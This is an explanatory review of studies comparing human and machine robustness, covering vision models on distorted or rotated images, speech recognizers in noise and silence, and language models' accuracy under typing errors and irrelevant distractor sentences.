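*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with static, low contrast or blur. As in the 2018 experiments, people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. They made 85,120 judgements in all.

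The best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 image sets, but people did better on blur, sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, and pictures whose shape and texture conflicted. Two models had higher average accuracy than people across all 17 sets. One was a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and links them by attention, trained on 14 million images. The other was Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million images.

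Training on more images raised accuracy more than any improvement in design, which supports the coverage view. The results also count against the idea that a preference for shape protects a network. The five models trained on adversarial pictures relied on shape more than nearly all the others, but the more intensive this training was, the more accuracy a model lost to accidental damage. Turning a picture by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50 per cent.

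### Six invented distortions

The 2021 results did not show whether the models could handle new kinds of damage or had been trained on images with similar damage. Li and colleagues designed LAION-C to distinguish between these explanations, using six distortions too artificial to be common on the web. Each distortion has five strengths, from nearly harmless to so severe that either people or a standard network could only guess.

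Nineteen students made 11,400 judgements. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, and earned a small bonus for high accuracy. Li and colleagues gave the same task to 58 vision models and two general-purpose models, including GPT-4o. The most accurate model was EVA-G, a large vision transformer.

| Distortion | EVA-G | GPT-4o | Best person | Average person |
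|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: small photographs of matching colour replace each tile | 48.8% | 42.8% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Glitch: strips and colours shift sideways | 70.8% | 65.1% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Vertical lines: short bent strokes redraw the picture | 53.6% | 45.4% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Luminance: alternate squares get lighter and darker | 97.2% | 80.1% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Shapes: circles, stars and squares cover the picture | 81.0% | 54.2% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
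| Stickers: scraps of other photographs cover the picture | 53.4% | 36.5% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| All six | 67.5% | 54.1% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

EVA-G's overall lead comes from the luminance, shapes and stickers tests. The best person beat it on the other three, and people beat every model at the strongest setting of vertical lines. Each student worked on only two of the distortions, so the "best person" in the bottom row combines the top scorers on each, which favours people. Choosing the best network for each distortion in the same way would raise the machine score to at least 70 per cent.

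The models may have won on shapes and stickers without seeing the object better. At the strongest settings, the shapes and stickers hide more than nine-tenths of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models used whatever background remained visible. A patch of blue water, for example, makes "fish" a good guess.

Li and colleagues also suggest that training helped some of the EVA models, which had learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures. That task is something like this one, although the distortions themselves were new. Training can't be the whole explanation, because BEiT-v2, which learned in a similar way, got 44 per cent of the stickered pictures right but only 12 per cent of those covered in shapes.

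### How much was still in the pictures

Some of the distorted pictures look impossible to recognise, so Li and colleagues tested whether they still contained enough information to be classified correctly. They took a large vision transformer pretrained on web images and trained it further on more than 336,000 pictures with the six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2 to 80.6 per cent on mosaics, from 24.6 to 67.4 per cent on stickers, and from 19.4 to 90.0 per cent on vertical lines at their strongest setting.

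Missing information therefore didn't cause the loss of accuracy that the network later regained, which supports the coverage view. The strongest mosaics may be closer to a real limit, because accuracy on them reached only 47.7 per cent, though better training might have raised it further.

The same result shows that people missed information too. The best person got 58 per cent of the mosaics right, nearly 23 points below the retrained network. The comparison was uneven, because the students had only ten minutes of practice, on different distortions. Li and colleagues also think the retrained network probably relied on features that people wouldn't use, so part of the signal it found may have had little to do with the object.

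### Objects at odd angles

An object in a sharp picture can still be hard to recognize because of the viewpoint. For *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2025) made computer images of 51 objects, such as a lawn mower and a folding chair, both upright and turned to odd angles. The images had no background to provide clues. A range of models judged all 147 images, and 24 people judged 49 each, choosing between two names for each image.

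With unlimited time, people named 98.9 per cent of the rotated objects correctly. The best network trained only for vision scored 70.1 per cent, where guessing would score 50. The Claude and GPT-4 models also did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the exception, with 97.7 per cent.

When people saw each image for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, they lost most of their advantage over the networks. Their accuracy on rotated objects fell towards that of the networks, though they had much less trouble with upright objects. With no time limit, they looked for 2 seconds on average. The results are good evidence that people also fail when a test restricts them as tightly as it restricts machines, but most people have 2 seconds to look at an object outside a laboratory.

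The choice of images made the gap look larger than it was. Ollikka and colleagues chose the angles using another network, EfficientNet, which had got 45 of the 96 rotated images wrong. Similar networks were likely to fail on those too. On the rotated images that EfficientNet had got right, the best vision network scored 82 per cent and people were still nearly perfect, so the choice of images accounts for perhaps a third of the gap.

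Gemini's score shows that not all machines have this weakness. The experiment doesn't show whether Gemini had trained on more odd viewpoints, as the coverage view would suggest, or made better use of the ones it had.

### Counting shared mistakes

Two observers with the same accuracy may fail on quite different pictures. Error consistency, written κ, measures how far their failures overlap:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

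Agreement is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is the agreement their accuracies would produce if their mistakes were unrelated.

Suppose two observers each label 80 of 100 pictures correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64 pictures and both wrong on 4, so they should agree on 68 per cent. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, and they are both wrong on 12 pictures instead of 4. If they were both wrong on the same 20, κ would be 1.

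On LAION-C, error consistency between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4. At 0.4, two observers who are each right 80 per cent of the time would share about half their mistakes. Li and colleagues conclude that the newer models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

The κ scores are low partly because the models are more accurate than people. If a model gets 67.5 per cent of pictures right and a person gets 47 per cent, κ can't exceed 0.6, even if the person also gets wrong every picture the model gets wrong. LAION-C also has only one person's answer for each picture, so it can't show how well people agree with one another.

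### Distortions graded by human difficulty

The 2021 experiment did show the same pictures to several people, and Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed its data. They graded each type and strength of damage by how much it lowered human accuracy:

difficulty score = (average on damaged pictures − average on clean pictures) / spread on clean pictures

They converted accuracies to log-odds first, and the spread is the standard deviation between people. The score puts blur and static, which have no common unit, on one scale. A more negative score means a harder condition.

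The scores fell into four bands. People did no better than chance in the hardest band, and Xu and colleagues left it out of their comparison of models because little can be learned from mistakes there. Those pictures may not contain the information needed to answer correctly, although LAION-C shows that human failure alone doesn't prove this.

Vision-language models, here mainly versions of CLIP, made the most human-like mistakes overall. Convolutional networks were closer to people than vision transformers were when the images were mildly damaged, but vision transformers were closer when the damage was severe. Under severe blur and static, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people was close to zero. An experiment that tested only one level of damage could therefore find either design more human-like, depending on the level.

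No model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with one another. This is hard to explain under the fourth view, because people and models saw the same pictures and chose from the same 16 categories, and people had only a fifth of a second to look. Caglar and colleagues found a similar difference in the 2018 data, where ordinary networks were about as accurate as people but made more lopsided errors. Either fragile cues or narrow training could explain these differences, and neither study separates the two.

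When pictures were mildly damaged, people tended to get the same ones wrong and often gave the same wrong answer. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that some pictures contain a misleading cue, which a little damage makes more convincing. When the damage was severe, people's mistakes had less in common.

### Newer vision models

Most of these experiments used models that are now old. Three tests from 2026 include newer ones, but none involves naming objects in damaged photographs.

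*DistortBench* (2026) tests how well models and people can identify the kind of damage done to an image. The best of 18 models was right 61.9 per cent of the time, slightly above the average person's 60.2 per cent. A majority vote among people reached 65.7 per cent, but on only 233 images, so its lead over the best model is uncertain. GPT-5.4 scored 51.6 per cent, behind several smaller models.

In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the models received the same practice images as people. The best models outperformed young adults at telling real portraits from AI-generated ones, but changing the practice images changed about a quarter of the models' answers.

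*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) sets tasks that require looking back and forth across a picture, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent, while GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3. As with the rotated objects, people seem to benefit greatly from looking longer. These results concern searching and counting, so they are weak evidence of how the same models would perform in fog.

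### Speech over noise

Researchers describe noise in a recording by the signal-to-noise ratio, measured in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the speech and the noise are equally powerful, and at 10 dB the speech is ten times as powerful. The usual score for a transcript is

word accuracy = 1 − (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of wrong words, D the number left out, I the number added and N the number actually spoken.

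de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, compared 20 listeners with several speech recognizers on English recordings between −2.5 and 10 dB. The recordings lasted 11 seconds on average, and listeners could pause and replay them, so time pressure doesn't explain their mistakes. Some versions had first gone through a program meant to remove the noise. The last column uses NCSN++M, the program that generally left the speech easiest to recognize.

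| Word accuracy | Clean | Noisy | Noisy, then cleaned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% | 81.2% |
| Parakeet (newer recognizer) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 89.8% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo (newer recognizer) | 98.1% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| wav2vec2 (older recognizer) | 96.1% | 70.2% | 81.1% |
| QuartzNet (older recognizer) | 94.6% | 58.2% | 71.2% |

People lost nearly 10 points in noise, while Parakeet lost only 2. The older recognizers were about as good as people on clean speech but lost far more in noise. Parakeet and Whisper had trained on much larger collections that included noisy speech, which fits the coverage view, although their designs also differ from the older systems.

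The last column illustrates the theorem that processing can't add information. Removing noise also removes or distorts some of the speech, so people and the newer recognizers transcribed it less accurately. Removing noise helped the older recognizers because they hadn't been using all the information in the noisy recording. de Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the newer recognizers also had little training on the artefacts that noise-removal programs leave behind.

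The scoring slightly favours machines. Leaving a word out counts the same as writing a wrong one, so a recognizer loses nothing by always guessing and is sometimes right, whereas the listeners had instructions to mark speech they couldn't understand. Whisper also sometimes repeated a phrase over and over, and one word-accuracy score in the wider tests fell to −2,061 per cent, or about 22 errors for every word spoken. When calculating averages, de Oliveira and colleagues counted any score below zero as zero.

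An earlier experiment gave a similar result. *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared Whisper large-v3 with native British English listeners in static-like noise and in pub noise. Whisper beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where idw, a German science news service, reports that the two were level.

Speech recognizers may score well on published recordings partly because they have memorized some of the material. For *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), researchers silenced names and numbers in well-known test recordings, and some leading recognizers still output the missing words. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) applies the same test to numbers because they can rarely be guessed from context. A recognizer that outputs a silenced number has probably learned something about that particular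 set of recordings, and this could inflate machine scores in other comparisons too.

### Echoes and unpredictable words

Speech recognizers lose some of their advantage when they can't predict the next word. Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, tested Whisper with sentences that audiologists use to diagnose hearing loss and measured the signal-to-noise ratio at which it recognized half the words. On unpredictable English sentences, the largest version performed like a person with a mild hearing impairment.

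The same model needed another 4.9 dB for German, or speech about three times as powerful for the same noise. Noise doesn't remove more information from German than from English, so the difference suggests uneven training. In rooms with echoes, the model was at least 5.9 dB worse than people. Hoffner and colleagues estimate that it could beat listeners with normal hearing on English in a room without echoes.

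Licence plates offer even less context than an unpredictable sentence, since one letter or digit barely helps predict the next. In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), people listened to damaged radio recordings of New Jersey plate numbers and generally did better than all the tested versions of Whisper and Google's recognizer. The lack of context may explain this gap, but the recognizers may also have had little training on speech damaged in this way.

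An ideal observer would use context to predict words, but context becomes a fragile cue when a speech recognizer gives it too much weight relative to the sound.

### Words that nobody spoke

In the extreme case, a recording contains no speech and the correct transcript is blank. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested Whisper large-v3 on 1,810 such clips. The model wrote words for 61.9 per cent of the 42 clips of room noise, 97.0 per cent of the music clips and 89.9 per cent of the clips of other sounds.

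Published rates vary widely with the audio and with what counts as an invention. Whisper wrote at least a full stop for every one of Zolkepli's clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 40.3 per cent for sounds without speech, and a study of recorded speech in which about 1 per cent of transcripts contained invented material. Inventions in that study were more common when the recording had long pauses. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), systems based on three newer recognizers also wrote text for 25 to 29 per cent of files that contained only noise.

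Whisper combines evidence from the audio with a prediction of what text is likely to come next. When the audio provides little evidence, the output depends mostly on the prediction and is still a fluent sentence. Zolkepli attributes this to training data. Developers usually cut recordings down to the parts with speech, so very few training examples have a blank transcript as the correct answer.

Adding sounds without speech to the training data helps, but can do harm if they are the only addition. One Malaysian version of Whisper, trained partly on such sounds, wrote words for only 16.7 per cent of the room-noise clips. But it also recovered only 41.1 per cent of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8 per cent for the original, apparently because it had learned to write less in general.

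To fix this, Zolkepli added synthetic recordings of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, so that the model was trained on each phrase both as a mistake and as a correct answer. The best version wrote words for 2.4 per cent of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7 per cent of the spoken phrases. It still wrote words for 47.8 per cent of real recordings without a voice, down from 99.9 per cent. The result supports the coverage view, but it also shows that a model can learn the wrong thing from silence even when its training set includes it.

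Zolkepli did not test human listeners, but few people would transcribe a sentence from a recording of an empty room. When people are unsure of real speech, they tend to leave gaps. UZH News, the University of Zurich's news site, reports that Patman and Chodroff's listeners often wrote fragments of sentences, while Whisper was more likely to complete the sentence with wrong information. Fluent errors like these are much harder for a reader to spot than gaps in a transcript.

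### Two people talking at once

A second voice is harder to ignore than static because it contains words. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used 96 synthetic English conversations in which, while one person was talking, a speaker in the background mentioned a fact the listener needed. It varied the loudness of the background voice relative to the foreground one.

When the background voice was 8 dB louder, three hired listeners picked up the fact 98.5 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model at this task, scored 62.5 per cent. When the background voice was 8 dB quieter, people scored 15.5 per cent and Gemini 15.6 per cent.

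The fact was plainly audible in the louder recordings, so the 36-point gap there is due to the model. Missing information could explain the low scores in the quieter recordings, but two equally poor scores don't prove it. Three listeners are too few to say much about people in general. *RAIL* (2026), a broader test of listening, found a similar division of strengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat people overall, by 76.8 to 63.3, but people outscored every model on the part that tests the processing of sound itself.

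As the background voice became quieter, the three models that Xiong and colleagues examined most closely also gave the louder speaker's fact as the answer more often, and this error rose from 6.9 to 18.4 per cent of all their responses. The louder voice was clear, so these models had recognised a usable fact but gave it as the answer to the wrong question.

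## How typing errors and irrelevant sentences damage a language model's answer

A typing error can damage a language model's answer because it breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, and sometimes changes a number that the answer depends on. An irrelevant sentence leaves the question intact but draws some of the model's attention away from it. Both kinds of noise can make small models much less accurate. The large recent models tested lose less accuracy on average, though irrelevant text still changes their answers to some questions.

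### One word in ten misspelt

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested four small models that anyone can download and inspect on 1,000 questions from each of four standard test sets. They altered one word in ten, either by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("expkains") or by swapping two adjacent letters ("meltde"). For comparison, they added fillers such as "um" and "you know" without changing any words. The table gives the results on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems.

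| Accuracy on GSM8K | Original | Adjacent-key errors | Swapped letters | Added fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5% | 70.6% | 56.9% | 84.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 72.9% | 58.6% | 80.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% | 70.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 27.6% | 20.1% | 37.8% |

Qwen's accuracy fell below 20 per cent when either kind of error altered three words in ten, but it was still 84 per cent with fillers at the same rate.

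Zhu and colleagues conclude that arithmetic suffers most, but this depends on how one measures the drop. Guessing scores almost nothing on GSM8K, an arithmetic test, but 50 per cent on PIQA, which asks for the better of two ways to do an everyday task. Adjacent-key errors cut Qwen's PIQA score from 89.2 to 72.5 per cent, 43 per cent of the way down to guessing, while the same errors cut its arithmetic score by only 16 per cent of the way. With three words in ten altered, all four models did about as well on PIQA as they would have by guessing.

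### From one wrong letter to scattered attention

The program that cuts text into tokens keeps common words whole. "Explains" may be a single token, but the typo "expkains" is not in the vocabulary, so the program might cut it into "exp", "k" and "ains". The model then starts with three sets of numbers learned from other words, and has to combine them to recover the meaning of "explains".

The broken pieces also take attention away from the rest of the question. A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers, each with its own attention step, and Zhu and colleagues measured how much attention went to the broken pieces. In one arithmetic problem, adjacent-key errors raised the number of tokens from 48 to 63. In the middle layers, 67 per cent of Llama's attention went to the broken pieces, leaving a third for the names, numbers and instructions that mattered. Llama's answer changed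 from the correct 14 to 4, a number it had copied from the question.

However, the amount of attention a model gives to damaged tokens is a poor predictor of how much accuracy it loses. When one word in ten had swapped letters, damaged tokens took about 31 per cent of Qwen's attention and 10 per cent of Llama's, but accuracy over the four question sets fell by nearly the same amount, 16.7 points for Qwen and 15.7 for Llama. Llama also gave damaged tokens more attention on yes-or-no reading questions than on arithmetic, but lost far more accuracy on arithmetic.

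### Is the splitting to blame?

Typing errors make a prompt stranger and also longer, because misspelt words take more tokens. To separate the two effects, Zhu and colleagues gave Llama 500 arithmetic problems in several versions, including one padded with neutral words to match the length of the misspelt versions.

| Version | Average tokens | Broken tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59 | 0% | 69.4% |
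| Added fillers | 63 | 1% | 68.6% |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 1% | 66.2% |
| Adjacent-key errors | 62 | 8% | 64.2% |
| Swapped letters | 62 | 8% | 68.2% |

The results fit poorly with their claim that splitting does the harm, for which they cite the 2-point gap between padding and adjacent-key errors. That gap is ten questions, and padding alone lowered the score by more than that. Swapped letters broke just as many tokens as adjacent-key errors but did less harm than padding. The losses are also much smaller than the 18 and 28 points that the same model lost to the same kinds of error in the main test.

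Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the swapped letters don't fit their explanation, and rely more on a statistical analysis of 4,160 cases that the models had answered correctly before the damage. Cases with more broken tokens were more likely to go wrong, even after an adjustment for length. But a prompt with more broken tokens also has more misspelt words, so this analysis can't separate the effect of the splitting from that of the misspelling.

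A cleaner test is to split words without misspelling them. The word "cat" is normally one token, but a program can feed it to the model as "c" and "at", or as three letters. Zheng, Liu and colleagues did this to whole prompts in *Broken Tokens?* (2025). Across 20 question sets, Qwen2.5-7B kept 93 per cent of its performance when the text was split at random and 91 per cent when it was split into single letters. Llama-3.1-8B was less robust, losing 12 points on GSM8K with random splits and 16 with single letters.

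Llama's performance therefore fell less when nearly all of the text was split into unusual pieces than when one word in ten was misspelt. The two studies worded their prompts differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that unusual splitting causes only part of the damage from misspellings.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, examined how three models internally process text split into letters. In the early layers, letters of the same word attend to one another, and the numbers that represent them come to resemble those of the whole word. When the researchers blocked this attention, the models rebuilt fewer words in this way and answered fewer questions correctly. Gemma-2-9B, which rebuilt nearly all words, scored only 4 to 8 points lower on letter-by-letter text, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B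 scored more than 30 points lower.

A misspelling makes this rebuilding harder because the letters no longer spell the intended word, so the model must also use the rest of the sentence. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) found that models use both neighbouring words and the wider text to repair typos.

### A swapped digit makes a different question

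Some typing errors remove information needed to find the right answer. Suppose you have to work out how much a baker earns from 48 loaves at 2 dollars each. If a typing error turns 48 into 84, even a perfect reader will answer 168 dollars instead of 96, because nothing in the problem shows that the number is wrong.

When Zhu and colleagues swapped characters in arithmetic problems that the models had previously solved, the models got 77 per cent wrong if a swap hit a number and 33 per cent wrong if none did. Once the analysis accounted for whether a swap hit a number, neither the share of damaged tokens nor the amount of diverted attention helped to predict which answers would change. The study describes its errors as preserving the meaning of a question, but swaps that hit a number don't.

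Part of the measured loss in arithmetic is therefore unavoidable error that people would make too. The 33 per cent is harder to explain this way. Sperduti (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, found that few English words become identical when their inner letters are scrambled, and that those which do, such as "form" and "from", can usually be told apart by context. A misspelt word normally keeps its information, and people reading scrambled words mostly slow down rather than misunderstand.

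Misspellings also do less harm in text that isn't needed to answer the question. In a further test, Zhu and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to arithmetic problems. Misspelling the relevant part lowered the score by 21 points, while misspelling a stretch of the same length in the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5 points, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance.

### Repairing attention and words separately

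Zhu and colleagues tested whether the broken words or the diverted attention did the harm by repairing each inside the model while it read a damaged question. They first ran the original question and recorded where the model directed its attention and the numbers that represented each word. They then put one or both of these into the run with swapped letters. Each model answered 100 arithmetic problems, so the table reports results as numbers of questions.

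| Change in right answers out of 100 | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from swapped letters | −34 | −24 | −22 | −14 |
| Repair of attention only | −14 | −6 | −13 | −23 |
| Repair of words only | +19 | +6 | −6 | +3 |
| Repair of both | +24 | +13 | +10 | −7 |

Each repair is compared with the damaged score. Repairing attention alone made every model worse, though chance could explain the decline in Mistral. Repairing both helped three of the four models. The result for the fourth, Qwen, is too uncertain to count as harm.

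Zhu and colleagues explain that correct attention does harm because the model now attends strongly to the right place, but the content there is wrong, such as 84 loaves instead of 48. The findings on word rebuilding suggest a further reason. A model reading broken words needs the pieces of each word to attend to one another, and the attention pattern from the original question lacks this step because its words were whole. In another test, suppressing attention to unusual tokens lowered Llama's arithmetic accuracy by up to 31 points, so at least some of the "diverted" attention was useful.

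The test is less informative about how much each kind of damage matters. Repairing the words also restores any swapped digits, so some of the recovery comes from giving the model information the damaged question had lost. The repair also requires the original text, which nobody has when a real user makes a mistake.

### Why spell-checking was unreliable

Zhu and colleagues tested whether correcting the spelling before the model reads the question helps, using Llama on 100 questions of each type. With adjacent-key errors, a spell-checker led to three more right answers on reading questions and two more on arithmetic, but with swapped letters it led to one fewer and four fewer, respectively. Changes this small could all be chance, so the results show no reliable benefit.

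A spell-checker can't detect that 84 should be 48, because both are valid numbers. It can also pick the wrong word. "Tiem" is one swap away from both "time" and "item", and a wrong choice reads fluently, which removes the odd spelling that could have signalled an error to the model. Zhu and colleagues' automatic corrector restored the right word about two-thirds of the time and didn't reliably improve accuracy for any of the four models.

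Asking Llama to rewrite the question was riskier. Its score on reading-comprehension questions with adjacent-key typing errors fell from 73 to 13 per cent because it changed details in the passage that the answers depended on. Using a much larger model to do the rewriting recovered all of the loss on those questions but none on the others.

### Larger and newer models

Increasing a model's size protects it against some typing errors more than others. In a test of 100 arithmetic problems, Llama-3.3-70B's score fell by only 1 point with adjacent-key errors but by 13 points with swapped letters.

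Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that can answer directly or reason first. Without reasoning, its average score over the four sets fell from 90.8 per cent to 81.5 with adjacent-key errors and to 85.8 with swapped letters. With reasoning set to high, it fell further, from 90.5 to 75.8 and 81.8 respectively. The researchers suggest that an early misreading carries through a long chain of reasoning. Each set had only 100 questions, though, and much of the difference comes from one set, HellaSwag, which asks how a short description continues. The result is a reason to doubt that reasoning corrects for typing errors, but only weak evidence that it makes their effect worse.

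Other tests have found much smaller losses. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six open models on French questions. Adjacent-key and similar typing errors at the highest setting lowered their scores by between 0.9 and 4 points, and the larger models in each family lost less. *LANTERN* (2026) reports a fall of 10.6 per cent for one small model on MMLU, a broad test of exam knowledge, but no clear trend on GPQA, a set of hard science questions on which small models probably had little accuracy to lose. The studies damaged different amounts of text, so their figures don't directly contradict one another, but a 15-point loss from typing errors is clearly not a general rule.

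A high score on clean text doesn't guarantee that a model will handle typing errors well. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on working out what a user wants from a short request. The model with the best clean score, Qwen2-7B, lost nearly nine times as many points to typing errors as its successor of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B. Typing requests entirely in lower case didn't measurably reduce the scores of the more accurate models.

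### Typing errors in legal questions

These losses matter most to people who have nobody to tidy up their questions. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, point out that about three-quarters of civil cases in American state courts involve someone without a lawyer. Tests of legal AI use questions that experts have already organized and cleared of irrelevant facts. Lou and Shin argue that such tests show how well a model can serve a lawyer, but little about how well it serves a tenant typing out an account of an eviction.

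To illustrate the effect, researchers tested three small OpenAI models on 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a set of law school exam questions. Some versions of the questions had a typing error in every second, third or fourth word. Others had sentences describing beautiful scenery placed around the question or scattered through it. Accuracy generally fell, though more errors didn't always lower it further, and the models' ranking changed. Several answers from the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, began with a note that something was probably a typo, so identifying an error doesn't guarantee a right answer.

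Lou and Shin call the experiment a primer and draw no firm conclusions from it. Most people make far fewer errors than one in every two words, and a litigant's irrelevant facts would usually be about the dispute, making them harder to dismiss than the experiment's sentences about scenery. Lou and Shin also worry that the gap between tidy and untidy questions will widen as models improve. The smaller losses of larger models in the French test suggest the opposite, at least for typing errors.

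### "Computers are useful"

The scenery sentences are distractors, meaning input that is irrelevant to the answer. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, studied how a distractor affects a model that already knows the answer. Their main example is the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is". Putting another sentence before it changes the model's score for "Berlin", which the model uses to calculate the probability that "Berlin" is the next token.

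| Sentence placed first | Change in Berlin's score |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers does almost as much harm as the false one about Munich, although it doesn't suggest another capital.

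If every other token's score stayed the same, a change of −1.1 would multiply the odds of "Berlin" by e^(−1.1), or about a third. If a model had given "Berlin" a probability of 90 per cent (odds of 9 to 1), this change would lower it to 75 per cent (3 to 1). The longer sentence would lower it to about 47 per cent. "Berlin" might still be the most probable token in both cases, so a distractor can make an answer less probable without changing it.

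Across a larger set of facts, short irrelevant sentences lowered the right answer's score in four of the five models tested, but raised it by about 0.5 in the fifth, Qwen2.5-7B.

### Ten heads in a thousand

Each layer's attention step consists of many small units called attention heads, which work in parallel and attend to different things. The models that Kukreja and colleagues studied most have roughly a thousand heads each. The researchers looked for heads that attended to the irrelevant sentence and also supported the right answer less than before, and called them "intrusion heads".

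Without a distractor, these heads attend mainly to the question and to a marker at the start of the text. A head's attention always adds up to 100 per cent, so when "Computers are useful" comes first and takes some of it, the question and the marker get less. The heads then add support for "computers" and related words, and add less for "Berlin". Support for "Berlin" falls mostly because the question contributes less, and the sentence about computers directly lowers it very little. The model's information about Germany is still there, but these heads pass on less of it.

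The remedy is to stop the heads from attending to the extra text. If a fifth of a head's attention goes to the distractor, blocking it removes that contribution and multiplies the weight on the remaining text by 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25. Kukreja and colleagues used simple facts to choose about ten heads in each model, leaving out any that were important for finding answers in useful text. They then blocked the same heads from attending to irrelevant material added to four harder tests: two of arithmetic, one of general knowledge and one of medical research.

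On one of the arithmetic tests, an irrelevant sentence cut Mistral-7B's accuracy from 66 to 38 per cent. Blocking the heads raised it to 51 per cent, recovering 13 of the 28 lost points, or 46 per cent. For Llama-3.1-8B, blocking recovered 71 per cent of the loss. The average recovery over all four tests was 57 per cent. That average uses 63 per cent for the medical test, but a more detailed table in the same study gives 45 per cent, which would lower the average to about 52 per cent.

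The mechanism explains only part of the Berlin example. In Llama, short irrelevant sentences lowered the right answer's score by 1.45 on average, and blocking the ten heads raised it by only about 0.01. Replacing the whole output of the twenty highest-ranked heads with their output for the question alone recovered 24 per cent of the loss. Most of the damage to simple facts therefore seems to arise elsewhere in the model. The effect of the ten heads on the harder tests is better evidence of their role.

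### When the extra text is useful

A model that ignored everything before the question would be safe from distractors, but it couldn't use a document it was given. Kukreja and colleagues therefore checked what happened when the extra sentence contained the answer. Blocking a closely related set of 14 to 17 heads removed roughly 5 to 24 per cent of the sentence's boost to the right answer's score, depending on the model. This loss was modest, but the worst case was more serious. For Pythia-6.9B, adding one supposedly irrelevant medical abstract had raised accuracy from 62 to 66 per cent, and blocking the heads cut it to 57, lower than with no extra abstract.

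Useful and irrelevant text often appear together, as in search results. When both were present, blocking the attention heads' access to both made the right answer less probable in three of five models. Blocking access to only the irrelevant text avoids this, but someone has to identify that text first because the method can't.

It also needs access to the inside of the model, which users of commercial systems don't have. Most of the models tested were small, and none was a current frontier system. Irrelevant sentences harm larger models too. Adding one cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B on arithmetic from 57.8 to 40.8 per cent and that of Qwen2.5-72B from 90 to 84. Kukreja and colleagues showed that a full repair, which uses the model's internal state from the undisturbed question, also worked on these larger models. They did not report results for blocking ten heads in them, so the errors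 in larger models may not come from such a small set of heads.

### Steady averages and changed answers

Frontier models look much more resistant. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang's *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of invented words before questions from four question sets. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any set, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1.

In those averages, gains on some questions cancel out losses on others. If the extra text makes a model 50 percentage points more likely to answer 10 questions correctly and 50 points less likely to answer another 10 correctly, its average stays the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore collected 20 answers to each question with the invented words and 20 without, and measured the change on each question. The table gives their results for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The last two columns leave out the variation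 that chance alone would produce.

| Model | Change in overall accuracy | Average change per question, up or down | Loss on the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 points | 2.4 points | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 points | 4.6 points | 26.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 points | 5.9 points | 17.6 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 points | 8.3 points | 47.3 points |

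The models in the table answered with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Even ten tokens of invented words had some effect.

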